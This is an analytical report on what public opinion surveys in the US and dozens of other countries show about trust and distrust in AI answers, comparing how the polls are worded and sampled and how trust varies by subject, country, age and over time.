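# What public opinion polls show about trust and distrust in AI outputs

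## What the polls ask, and what would count as too much or too little trust

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, pollsters and university teams have asked people in dozens of countries whether they trust artificial intelligence. Most respondents express doubt, yet more people use AI each year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, while 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that daily chatbot use among Americans rose from 6% to 11% in two years, and that 49% had little or no confidence that information from AI is reliable. Use is rising outside the United States too. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject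 AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents in nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same pattern. The computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal, commenting on the poll, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking", but the two findings may be compatible. People may check what a chatbot tells them, or use it only where a mistake would do little harm. Some people who distrust AI may not use chatbots, since about half of US adults never do. Respondents who say they distrust AI may also be thinking of something other than its answers.

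In this report, an AI output is anything an AI system produces for a user, such as a chatbot's answer, a search summary or a recommendation. Stated trust is how much people tell pollsters they trust AI, as distinct from how they act. Distrust is low stated trust, whether or not the AI's record warrants it. Over-trust means trusting or relying on an output more than its accuracy warrants, and under-trust means doing so less than its accuracy warrants. Calibration is how closely people's trust in an output matches how often it is right.

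Over-trust and under-trust depend on how a person's trust compares with the AI's accuracy, and an opinion poll normally measures only trust. Suppose two people each say they trust about half of what a chatbot tells them. One asks it about local by-laws, which it gets right half the time. The other asks it to translate simple letters, which it does correctly 95% of the time. A pollster records the same answer from both, but the first person is well calibrated and the second under-trusts. A low trust score is evidence of distrust, but identifying under-trust also requires a measure of the AI's accuracy on the kinds of questions respondents ask it.

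A user's overall level of trust can match a tool's accuracy even when she often misjudges individual answers. Suppose a tool is right 70 times in 100, and a user accepts 70 of every 100 answers but has no idea which are right. On average, she will accept 21 wrong answers and reject 21 right ones, for a total of 42 errors in 100 answers.

Pollsters can measure under-trust more directly by stating the AI's accuracy in the question. Quinnipiac asked people whose reading of a medical scan they would rely on if it were proven that an AI tool reads scans more accurately than a human. 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose the human alone, and 81% wanted both. The 14% appear to under-trust AI, at least in their stated preference. The 81% are harder to classify, because a doctor and an AI together might do better than either alone, and the question didn't say whether they would.

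### Who runs the surveys, and whom they reach

The Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan research organisation that gets most of its money from its parent body, The Pew Charitable Trusts. It recruits a standing panel by writing to randomly chosen US addresses. This gives it a probability sample, meaning one selected at random from the population, so statisticians can calculate the sampling error. For the February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, that error was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. The cumulative response rate, which accounts for refusals and drop-outs at every stage, was 3%. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, party and other traits.

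Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, runs its own poll. Live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, and in March 2026 they reached 1,397 US adults. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) also uses a probability sample, of 1,036 US adults from NORC's panel. USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, paid for that survey, and its staff worked on it with the pollsters.

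The international series mostly use online panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take surveys. From these, the pollster builds a sample that resembles the population on traits such as age and sex. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, commissions its surveys from the pollster YouGov and draws on outside funding. Its *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) covers six countries, with about 2,000 respondents in each, and its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) covers nine.

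The largest of the studies, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), had 48,340 respondents in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team conducted it between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells AI services. The team says it worked independently, though it took advice from a board that included industry experts. Edelman, a public relations firm that publishes the annual Trust Barometer, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025).

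Both firms have clients who might pay for help in winning trust. That is a reason to look at how the firms present their percentages, though not to think the percentages are false. Edelman, for instance, reports in its slides that trust is associated with enthusiasm for AI, then advises employers and AI companies on how to build trust.

The difference in sampling matters most where few people are online or well educated. In the KPMG study's Indian sample, 87% of respondents hold a university degree, a far higher share than in India as a whole. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge the skew in emerging economies and report that differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. Those controls help with comparisons within the sample, but they can't make up for the missing views of people who never join a survey panel, who probably use AI least. Edelman reports a margin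 of error of 3.1 points for each country, which is the figure for a simple random sample of 1,000. For an online sample filled by quota, the true uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount.

### Four objects of trust

"Trust in AI" in a headline can refer to at least four things.

Some pollsters ask about trust in AI's answers. Quinnipiac asked how much of the time people "can trust the information generated by AI", and AP-NORC asked how confident they are that such information is reliable and factual. These questions come closest to measuring trust in the accuracy of an output.

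Polls also ask about trust in AI as a technology. Edelman, for example, names artificial intelligence and asks respondents how much they trust it. Respondents may be thinking of ChatGPT, face recognition or a film. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. The rest gave a wide range of answers, including search engines, scams and generated pictures.

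People may also be judging the firms and governments behind AI. In the Pew survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, lack of confidence in government regulation rose 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and fell among Republicans from 70% to 61%. These opposite shifts reflect politics rather than changes in chatbots' accuracy.

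Finally, some polls ask about AI's effect on society, including jobs, schools and privacy. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports one such poll, in which 64% of Americans took that view. Someone can fear these effects because they think a chatbot's answers are excellent.

The four kinds of question can get different answers within a single survey. The Pew respondents leaned heavily toward a bad effect on society, but they were much more positive about what chatbots do for them personally. About three in ten said that chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said that chatbots hurt. The questions about answers are the most relevant to whether people believe AI outputs, and the rest provide background.

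### How the KPMG study measures trust

Gillespie and colleagues use a definition common in research on trust between people. They define trust in AI as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system, based on positive expectations about how it will behave. This willingness takes two forms: willingness to rely, which means being ready to act on an AI output as if it were accurate, and willingness to share information, which means being ready to give the system personal data so that it can do its job.

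Survey respondents first read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of four uses, with a description: generative AI, AI that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment, AI that helps managers with hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. Respondents answered seven items about that use, including how willing they were to rely on information from the system, share information about themselves, and simply trust it. They answered on a seven-point scale from completely unwilling to completely willing, with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle.

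Random assignment makes the comparison between uses fair, since the four groups of respondents should otherwise be alike. The share willing to trust was 52% for healthcare, 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for hiring. The overall figure of 46% averages these four. Only a quarter of respondents were asked specifically about generative AI, so the 44% is the better figure for chatbots. Each country supplied about 1,000 respondents, so Estonia counts about as much in the average as India.

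A score that combines reliance with data sharing also somewhat overstates people's readiness to act on what an AI system tells them. For healthcare AI, 57% were willing to share information but only 48% were willing to rely on the output, and the other uses showed a gap in the same direction.

The study separately measures perceived trustworthiness, the judgement that AI systems are able, safe and ethical. A person can hold that judgement and still be unwilling to rely on them. 58% saw AI systems as trustworthy, 12 points more than were willing to trust them. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the gap to risk, because relying on a system exposes a person to its mistakes and approving of it does not. 65% thought AI could give accurate output and a helpful service, while 52% thought it safe and ethical. Some of the reluctance to trust AI, then, concerns privacy and harm and would remain even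 if every answer were correct.

### Where the line falls

In the 2025 KPMG results, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, 19% were neither willing nor unwilling, and 35% were unwilling. Gillespie and colleagues list as a key finding that 54% are "wary", a figure that combines the neutral and unwilling groups. Combining the neutral and willing groups instead would show that 65% are not unwilling. Mean scores for generative AI, AI in hiring and AI in general were 3.9 to 4.0 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, so "undecided" describes the typical respondent at least as well as "wary" does.

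The same team treats the middle answer differently when it measures acceptance. The 72% it reports as accepting the use of AI includes 33% with high acceptance and 39% who accept it "moderately". There is a case for this, as moderate acceptance is still acceptance, while a neutral answer about trust is not trust. But the choice of categories sharpens the contrast between "54% wary" and "72% accept".

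Cut-offs also affect how puzzling the rise in AI use looks. In the study, the 66% of people who use AI regularly include those who do so only every few months; 38% use it weekly or daily. If 66% are regular users and 54% are wary, at least 20% must be both, because the two shares add up to 120%. The 38% who use AI at least weekly and the 35% who are plainly unwilling to trust it need not overlap at all, though many people surely belong to both groups. People who trust AI more also tend to use it more (the correlation is 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match), so there are fewer wary users than the two headline numbers suggest.

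Quinnipiac's question about how often AI information can be trusted offers four answers: "almost all of the time", "most of the time", "only some of the time" and "hardly ever". A woman who has found a chatbot dependable about cooking but often wrong about tax deadlines, which she now looks up, would describe her experience accurately by choosing "only some of the time". The same answer might be accurate for someone whose chatbot is right nine times in ten but who cannot tell which answers are wrong, and therefore checks everything that matters. Both people are well calibrated, and both fall within the 76% whom the pollsters count as trusting AI "either hardly ever" or "only some of the time". The 27% who chose "hardly ever" are more likely to trust AI too little, though that also depends on what they ask and which system they use.

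Edelman uses a nine-point scale and counts the top four points as trust, the bottom four as distrust and the fifth as neutral, so a six counts as much as a nine. It labels a country as trusting if at least 60% of respondents trust AI, neutral from 50% to 59%, and distrusting below that. Respondents who choose the midpoint do not count toward the trust percentage, so a country can be labeled distrusting even if more respondents trust AI than distrust it. Under that rule, the KPMG result of 46% willing to trust and 35% unwilling would count as distrust.

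## Polls on whether AI's answers can be trusted

About one in five Americans trust information from AI at least most of the time. In March 2026, 3% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they could trust it almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. The figures for April 2025 were 4%, 18%, 51% and 24%, according to the trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The differences are all within the 2026 survey's margin of error of 3.3 points, so they don't count as a change.

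AP-NORC asks how confident people are that information from AI, such as chatbots or search results, "is reliable and factual". Doubt on this question has fallen. The table groups the answers from both series, using AP-NORC's full results. "High" means extremely or very confident in the AP-NORC series, and most or almost all of the time in the other.

| Poll | Date | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
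| AP-NORC | October 2023 | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| AP-NORC | July–August 2024 | 5% | 30% | 64% |
| AP-NORC | July–August 2026 | 9% | 41% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac | April 2025 | 22% | 51% | 24% |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | 21% | 49% | 27% |

AP-NORC writes that confidence has "improved somewhat" since 2024. That wording is cautious, since the share of doubters fell 15 points and each survey had a margin of error of about 4 points. But most of the shift was to the middle answer, "somewhat confident", and fewer than one adult in ten is still very confident. The 2023 figure is harder to compare because that year's question mentioned only chatbots "like ChatGPT or Bing Chat".

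Answers to another AP-NORC question shifted in the same direction. The share of adults who thought that the results of AI chat programs were always or often based on factual information rose from 8% in 2024 to 16% in 2026. The share who answered "rarely" or "never" fell from 51% to 41%.

Quinnipiac may have found no such gain because its two surveys fall inside AP-NORC's two-year window, and confidence may have risen before April 2025 or after March 2026. The difference between the polls' questions may also explain it. Someone whose chatbot has improved might feel more confident in it and still say that AI can be trusted "only some of the time", particularly since Quinnipiac asks about everything AI generates. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

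Quinnipiac and AP-NORC probably found more similar public views than their headline numbers suggest. Quinnipiac's 76% counts its middle answer as low trust, while AP-NORC's 49% leaves its middle answer out. The wording of those answers also matters, because "only some of the time" sounds like a complaint and "somewhat confident" sounds like mild approval.

AI's low scores are less striking when compared with those of other sources. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, 18% of Americans said that reporting from the media was always or often based on factual information, compared with 16% for AI chat programs and 10% for decisions made by policymakers. Some of the distrust of AI therefore seems to reflect a general distrust of public information, although more people chose "rarely" or "never" for AI chat programs (41%) than for the media (34%).

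### Named chatbots and AI search answers

In June and July 2025, Simon and colleagues asked people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States how much they trusted each of 13 named AI chatbots and tools. Naming the products leaves less doubt about what respondents are judging. On average across the six countries, 29% trusted ChatGPT and 17% distrusted it. Every other product had a lower trust score, but many respondents had never heard of the products. To correct for this, the last column below divides the share who trust a chatbot by the share who had heard of it.

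| Chatbot | Trust | Distrust | Never heard of it | Trust among those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 17% | 27% | about 40% |
| Google Gemini | 18% | 11% | 50% | about 36% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12% | 7% | 68% | about 38% |
| Meta AI | 12% | 15% | 54% | about 26% |
| DeepSeek | 4% | 8% | 80% | about 20% |

ChatGPT's large lead in trust over Gemini and Copilot is mostly due to its being better known. Meta AI and DeepSeek remain well behind after adjusting for how well known each chatbot is, and more people distrust them than trust them. Respondents can choose "distrust" because they dislike that Meta runs Facebook and Instagram or that DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so these results don't show how often the public thinks the two chatbots are wrong.

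People were more trusting of the AI answers that Google and other search engines place above the usual list of links. Of all respondents, 54% recalled seeing one in the past week. Among this group of nearly 6,800 people, 50% trusted the answers and 20% distrusted them. This was the most favourable balance for any question about AI's answers in these surveys.

The 50% for AI search answers is higher than the 29% for ChatGPT partly because the figures cover different groups. Only people who knew they had seen an AI search answer were asked whether they trusted such answers, whereas the 29% is a share of everyone, including the quarter or so who had never heard of ChatGPT. Among people who had heard of it, the share was about 40%, which is still below 50%. Search answers may benefit from appearing on a page that people already use and trust.

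Simon and colleagues also asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words. Many praised speed and convenience, and one wrote that the answer was "usually close to what I'm looking for". Others thought AI knew more because it drew on so much material. Simon and colleagues connect these comments with the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for something good enough instead of searching for the best. If that is right, some of the 50% are saying only that the summaries are useful, not that they are accurate.

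### Users and non-users

People who use chatbots for news trust them far more than people who don't. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report of June 2026 found that 20% of people in its international sample trusted news from AI chatbots. The figure was 44% among users and 17% among non-users.

Those three numbers imply that users made up only about 11% of respondents, so the overall figure of 20% mostly reflects the opinions of non-users. Wider use alone would not raise the total much. If the share of users doubled to 22% and each group's level of trust stayed the same, the overall figure would rise only to 23%.

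The Reuters Institute takes the gap as a sign that users think chatbots perform reasonably well. Experience may well build trust, but people who already trusted chatbots were more likely to start using them, and a single survey can't separate these two effects. Even among users, 56% did not say they trusted the news they got from chatbots.

Some American adults say distrust is a reason they don't use chatbots. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 2,502 adults in the US who do not use chatbots about their reasons. Not trusting chatbots to give accurate information was a major reason for 45%, a minor reason for 30%, and not a reason for 23%. Non-users are about half the population, so around 23% of all American adults don't use chatbots and cite this distrust as a major reason.

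Non-users cited lack of interest more often than accuracy. Sixty percent named it as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 54% named concern about their personal information. Many of them would therefore still have other reasons not to use a chatbot even if it were more accurate.

People who avoid chatbots may still read AI's answers. Gottfried and colleagues report from the same survey that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Since 51% of adults do not use chatbots, at least 11% must read the summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10% were unsure whether they read the summaries, so the true share may be larger.

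### Politics, news and health

Trust also depends on the subject, and it is especially low for politics. In 2026, 7% of Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted information about the government from AI chatbots a great deal or quite a bit, while 71% trusted it only a little or not at all, down from 81% in 2024. Chatbots were the least trusted of the 15 sources in the 2026 poll. By comparison, 64% had little or no trust in social media, 54% in federal agencies and 48% in national newspapers.

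In the same part of the questionnaire, AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who get information about the government from a chatbot daily grew from 6% to 11%. Because the question covered only government information, these figures understate how many Americans use chatbots daily for any purpose.

The closest thing to a trend in trust in AI for election information comes from two AP-NORC polls that aren't directly comparable. In 2024, 7% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in AI chatbots to provide accurate information about the outcome of the presidential election. In 2026, 15% had that much trust in "AI-powered search results", which had replaced chatbots in the question, for information about the midterms. The change could reflect the new wording, the different election or a real gain in trust. AP-NORC's press release presents the two percentages as a rise in the *use*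 of AI search, but the full results show them as answers to the trust question.

In 2026, 15% of the public strongly trusted AI-powered search results, about the same as social media (13%) and well below government certifications of the results (34%). Since only a third strongly trusted even the official count, few could be expected to strongly trust an AI's report of it.

ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*, an Associated Press story about the 2024 poll, describes a man in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never ask it about the presidential election. He saw grammar as concrete, unlike political judgement. A single poll question about his overall trust in AI would have missed this distinction. His caution had some basis at the time, since election officials and researchers had found that AI tools did poorly on basic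 questions such as where to vote.

The share who trust chatbots for news, 20%, is lower than the 37% who told the Reuters Institute that they trust most news most of the time. People are even warier of news that AI writes without human involvement. In the 2025 survey, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a human journalist. Comfort depends on more than whether people believe the facts, though. For example, someone might object to AI-written news because it puts reporters out of work.

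The evidence on health is harder to classify as trust or distrust. Simon and colleagues found comments from people who treat an AI search answer as a first pass and then check it elsewhere, particularly on health or politics, but they describe these people as "many" without counting them. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, in which 29% of Americans used AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information. This measures trust in their own judgement, which a person can have because she expects some of the answers to be wrong.

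### Trust in answers and the general mood

American opinion of AI as a whole has worsened quickly. Quinnipiac found that the share of adults who expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The growth in pessimism therefore owes more to undecided people forming an opinion than to optimists changing theirs. Trust in AI's information hardly changed over the same 11 months.

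Confidence in AI's information and expectations of its effect on society diverge even more in AP-NORC's polls. The share of Americans who think AI will do more to hurt than to help society in the next ten years rose from 44% in September 2025 to 52% in the summer of 2026, within the two years in which that confidence improved. Simon and colleagues found a similar split within one survey. In 2025, 42% of their American respondents expected generative AI to make society worse, seven points more than a year earlier, and 30% expected it to make society better. Yet among the Americans who had recently seen AI search answers, 49% said they trusted them and 24% said they did not.

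Americans have become more worried about AI for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Quinnipiac found that 70% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. In AP-NORC's polls, the share who think AI will hurt the environment rose from 33% to 44% in under a year, while the share who think it will hurt them personally stayed at 26%. Pew found that 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure. More accurate answers would not remove these worries and could increase the worry about jobs.

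Quinnipiac's breakdowns show that general worry about AI can be separate from distrust of its answers, since the more worried groups do not trust the answers less. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI (49% against 28%), but about equally likely to trust its information most or almost all of the time (20% against 19%). Respondents who say they know a great deal about AI are more likely to be very concerned than those who say they know hardly anything (50% against 31%), and also about twice as likely to trust its information most or almost all of the time (25% against 12%).

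The two attitudes overlap in places. AP-NORC found that 34% of Americans expect AI to make it harder to tell true information about the government from false, while 22% expect it to make this easier. Some of the 34% are probably thinking of unreliable chatbots, and others of fake videos and invented stories that people make with AI. The poll also found that 46% expect AI to make it easier to understand complicated information or problems, while 22% expect it to make this harder.

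## How trust differs by country, by age and over time

Most polls that ask directly about AI's answers are American, and Americans trust AI less than people in many other countries do. Gillespie and colleagues found that 41% of US respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with an average of 39% across advanced economies and 57% across the 17 emerging ones. They used the International Monetary Fund's country groups, which count China and Saudi Arabia as emerging.

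### Trust by country

Nigeria had the highest share of people willing to trust AI, at 79%, followed by India (76%) and Egypt (71%). Finland had the lowest, at 25%, just below Japan (28%). The two groups of countries overlap, since trust is higher in Norway (54%) than in Chile (45%) or Poland (41%).

These percentages make countries look further apart than their average answers do. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, national averages run from 3.2 in Finland to 5.3 in Nigeria, and 45 of the 47 lie between 3 and 5. The average answer is close to "somewhat willing" in Nigeria and "somewhat unwilling" in Finland. Many people answer near the neutral point, so a modest difference in opinion produces a large difference in the percentage counted as trusting.

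People in every country rate AI's ability higher than its safety and ethics. In Finland, half think AI provides a helpful service and a third think it is safe, while in Egypt the figures are 83% and 72%. Twice as many Finns think AI is helpful as are willing to trust it, so much of their reluctance must come from something other than expecting bad answers.

Edelman surveyed five of the same countries in October 2025. The Pew Research Center also covered four of them in a survey of 25 countries, and *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

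| Country | Willing to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | Trust AI (Edelman) | More concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 68% | 87% | not surveyed |
| Brazil | 55% | 67% | 48% |
| Germany | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 36% | 39% |
| United States | 41% | 32% | 50% |

In both trust surveys, China and Brazil are well ahead of Germany, the UK and the US. Germany is last in one survey but ahead of the UK and the US in the other, so differences of ten points or less between rich countries mean little.

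Brazilians trust AI more than Germans do and are also more worried about it. In Edelman's poll, two-thirds of Brazilians trust AI, but only 35% say they embrace its growing use and 24% reject it. Pew found little enthusiasm anywhere. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. In India, more than three-quarters of KPMG's respondents were willing to trust AI, but 16% of Pew's respondents were mainly excited and 26% gave no answer.

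### How far sampling and answering habits explain the gap

Part of the gap between emerging and advanced economies comes from who takes online surveys. In the KPMG study, 92% of Indian respondents said they intentionally used AI tools at least every few months. Pew interviewed Indians in person within months of that survey and found that only 46% had heard or read even a little about AI, while 35% had heard nothing and 19% did not answer. In Nigeria, the KPMG figure for use was also 92%, but 61% of Pew's respondents had heard of AI. Some people may use AI tools without knowing the term, but hardly enough to explain gaps this large. The online respondents must differ greatly from the general population of both countries.

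Suppose the KPMG figure for India holds only for the 46% of adults who have heard of AI. Then about 35% of all Indian adults (76% of 46%) would be willing to trust it, and it would be badly wrong to say that three-quarters of Indians do. Most of the others would have no opinion, which is different from distrust. The same adjustment lowers the American figure only from 41% to 39%, because 95% of Americans have heard of AI.

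The gap between emerging and advanced economies remains after Gillespie and colleagues control for age and education, so a surplus of graduates in their emerging-economy samples probably does not explain it alone. But they acknowledge that online respondents in these countries also tend to be more urban and affluent, and the checks they report do not cover either trait. In their data, 69% of respondents who placed themselves in a high income group were willing to trust AI, compared with 45% in the middle group and 32% in the low group. The 37-point difference between the high and low groups is twice the gap between emerging and advanced economies.

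Sampling is a weaker explanation for China and Hungary. According to figures Edelman cites, 92% of people in China use the internet, about the same as in the US (93%), yet trust is 55 points higher in China. Chinese panels still over-represent graduates, who make up 76% of the KPMG sample there. Hungary's sample, with 31% graduates, does not. Only half of its respondents use AI regularly and 19% have had any training in it, yet 54% are willing to trust it. Online panels probably exaggerate the gap, most of all in the poorest countries, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

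Differences in how people answer surveys could also contribute, because people in some countries more readily agree with survey statements or choose the ends of a scale. If this were the main cause, respondents in emerging economies should also report more worry about AI, but fewer of them feel worried (56%, against 64% in advanced economies). Their average concern about AI's risks is the same as in advanced economies, at about 3.45 on a five-point scale.

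A habit of giving favourable answers, out of politeness or caution, would fit the data better, because it would raise reported trust without raising worry. Caution may matter in China, where Edelman left out its question about whether government leaders tell the truth about AI. A preference for middle answers could lower reported trust in Japan, where the average trust score matches Germany's at 3.5 but fewer respondents are on the willing side of the scale (28% against 32%). None of the three surveys measured these habits directly, so the size of their effect is unknown.

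### Institutions and benefits

Gillespie and colleagues modelled four possible influences on trust, estimating the link between each one and trust while holding the others constant. Confidence in institutions had by far the strongest link. This measure combines the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in governments, companies and other organisations to use AI in the public interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, so trust would be, on average, 0.62 standard deviations higher in a person whose institutional confidence was one standard deviation higher. The coefficients were 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for concern about risks.

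The model cannot show that better laws would raise trust. All the answers come from one survey at one time, and Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes. People who already like AI may be more relaxed about the rules that govern it. The two measures also overlap, because confidence that companies will use AI well is already a kind of trust in AI, so some of the 0.62 probably comes from measuring the same attitude twice.

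In a 2026 survey, the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, found that people who trust institutions more tend to be more optimistic about government use of AI. The link is weaker across countries, so trust in institutions may not explain why some countries are more optimistic than others.

The Pew results point the same way. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece the figures were 51% and 16%. But there is little sign of this pattern when Pew's national figures are compared with those of the KPMG study. About 70% of Germans and Dutch people trust their country to regulate AI, yet only about a third are willing to trust AI itself. In Nigeria, 46% trust their country to regulate AI, and 79% of KPMG's online sample are willing to trust it. Across the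 23 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.2, and it disappears if India is left out.

Confidence in companies may explain more of the gap in trust between countries than confidence in regulators does. In KPMG's survey, 84% of respondents in emerging economies had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to use AI in the public interest, compared with 64% in advanced economies.

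People in countries with more trust in AI are also less likely to expect it to leave them behind. When Edelman asked people to choose whether "people like me" would gain from generative AI or be left behind, 26% in China and 32% in Brazil expected to be left behind, compared with 49% in Germany, 54% in the US and 58% in the UK. Personal experience is also closely related to trust. In each of four countries, people who said generative AI had improved their understanding of complex ideas were at least 36 points more likely to trust AI than people who said it had made no difference. Trust may have led some of them to use AI more, or to judge its help more kindly.

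Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more useful where other services, such as medical care, are scarce. If so, high trust in an emerging economy is not necessarily over-trust. A woman with no clinic nearby may reasonably act on an AI diagnosis that someone who lives near one would treat as a reason to see a doctor.

### Age

In most countries, older people trust AI less than younger people do, but the gap varies widely. The table shows the share of each age group that trusts AI. The figures for the five countries come from Edelman, and the 47-country average comes from Gillespie and colleagues.

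| Country | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Brazil | 68% | 71% | 60% |
| Germany | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 59% | 39% | 18% |
| United States | 40% | 35% | 23% |
| 47 countries | 51% | 48% | 38% |

Age makes no real difference to trust in AI in China, but in the UK the youngest group is more than three times as likely as the oldest to trust it. The age gap is much smaller in the US than in the UK, mainly because young Americans trust AI much less than young Britons do.

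The older people in an online sample are those who are comfortable online. Gillespie and colleagues had trouble reaching people over 65 in eight countries. In Greece, for instance, this age group made up 27% of the population but 16% of the sample. Older people who are not online may well trust AI even less, or have no view of it.

Some of the age gap in trust may reflect differences in experience with AI. In the KPMG study, 84% of people aged 18 to 34 use AI at least every few months, compared with 44% of those 55 and over. Users tend to trust AI more, so the age gap would probably be smaller among users alone, but the published figures do not include that comparison.

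In the Quinnipiac University Poll, younger generations of Americans trust AI's information more often than older ones. The share who trust it most or almost all of the time is 26% in Gen Z (adults born from 1997), 25% among millennials, 21% in Gen X, 15% among baby boomers and 6% in the generation before them. The share who trust it "hardly ever" is 23% to 26% in the three youngest generations, 33% among baby boomers and 39% in the oldest generation. The clearest divide in the US is therefore between people over and under about 60. Even in Gen Z, nearly three-quarters trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever.

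Young Americans trust AI's answers more than older Americans do, but they are also more pessimistic about its effects. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that adults under 30 use AI more than older adults but are more likely to expect it to harm both society and themselves. Worry about jobs is probably one reason. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Gen Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers, many of whom have already retired.

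This pattern may be new, or it may depend on the question. When Pew asked Americans in June 2025 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 54% of those aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 47% of those under 35. Among the countries where Poushter and colleagues found a significant age gap, the US had the smallest. In Greece, the figures were 59% and 18%. The 2026 survey asked instead about AI's effects over the next 20 years, when today's young adults will be building careers.

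### Change since 2022

The two international series that repeat their questions show opposite trends. Gillespie and colleagues compared their latest results with those of their late-2022 survey of 17 countries, published in 2023 as *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Between 2022 and 2024, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, perceived trustworthiness fell from 63% to 56%, and the share of people who felt worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Edelman reported higher trust in October 2025 than in November 2023 in all five of its countries.

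The choice of countries cannot explain the conflict, because all five countries in Edelman's survey are among the 17. The table shows each country's average willingness to rely on AI, measured on the seven-point scale, and the share of people who told Edelman that they trust AI.

| Country | Willingness to rely, 2022 to 2024 | Trust in AI, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.0 to 4.4 | 53% to 67% |
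| China | 5.3 to 4.9 | 78% to 87% |
| Germany | 4.2 to 3.6 | 33% to 39% |
| United Kingdom | 4.1 to 3.7 | 26% to 36% |
| United States | 4.2 to 3.9 | 30% to 32% |

The two-point rise in the United States in Edelman's poll is too small to distinguish from chance. The other four changes are larger than sampling error alone would normally produce.

Gillespie and colleagues compared only the three uses they had asked about in both years, leaving out generative AI, so a change in the uses that people rated did not cause the KPMG decline either. But what people imagine when they read "AI in general" has probably changed. The 2022 survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot that could write an essay or invent a source.

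The simplest explanation for the difference between the two series is their dates. Trust may have declined in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when warnings about AI were constantly in the news, and then partly recovered. The KPMG comparison begins before that decline, and Edelman's begins a year into it. AP-NORC's American polls fit this explanation, since confidence in AI's information was low in 2023 and 2024 and higher in 2026. But no pollster asked the same question throughout the period, so the decline and recovery remain a guess.

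The surveys also ask different questions. Edelman asks how much people trust AI as a technology, and by 2025 many respondents were probably thinking of the chatbot on their phone. Two of the three uses in the KPMG comparison involve a doctor or an employer using AI to make decisions about other people. People could easily have come to trust their chatbots more while becoming less willing to let software screen their job applications.

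Gillespie and colleagues' own country figures do not support their explanation for the decline, which is that people became more careful about relying on AI as they used it more and learned its limits. If that were the cause, falling trust would be good news, because it would mean trust had become better calibrated. But willingness to rely on AI fell most in Japan, Brazil and Germany, where the share of employees using AI at work rose by only 2, 8 and 9 points. It fell about half as much in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, where that share rose by 23 to 29 points. Use at work is only one kind of experience, but people's self-rated knowledge of AI did not change either. It averaged 2.6 out of 5 in both years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were learning where AI goes wrong.

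## What people do with AI answers, and how accurate the answers are

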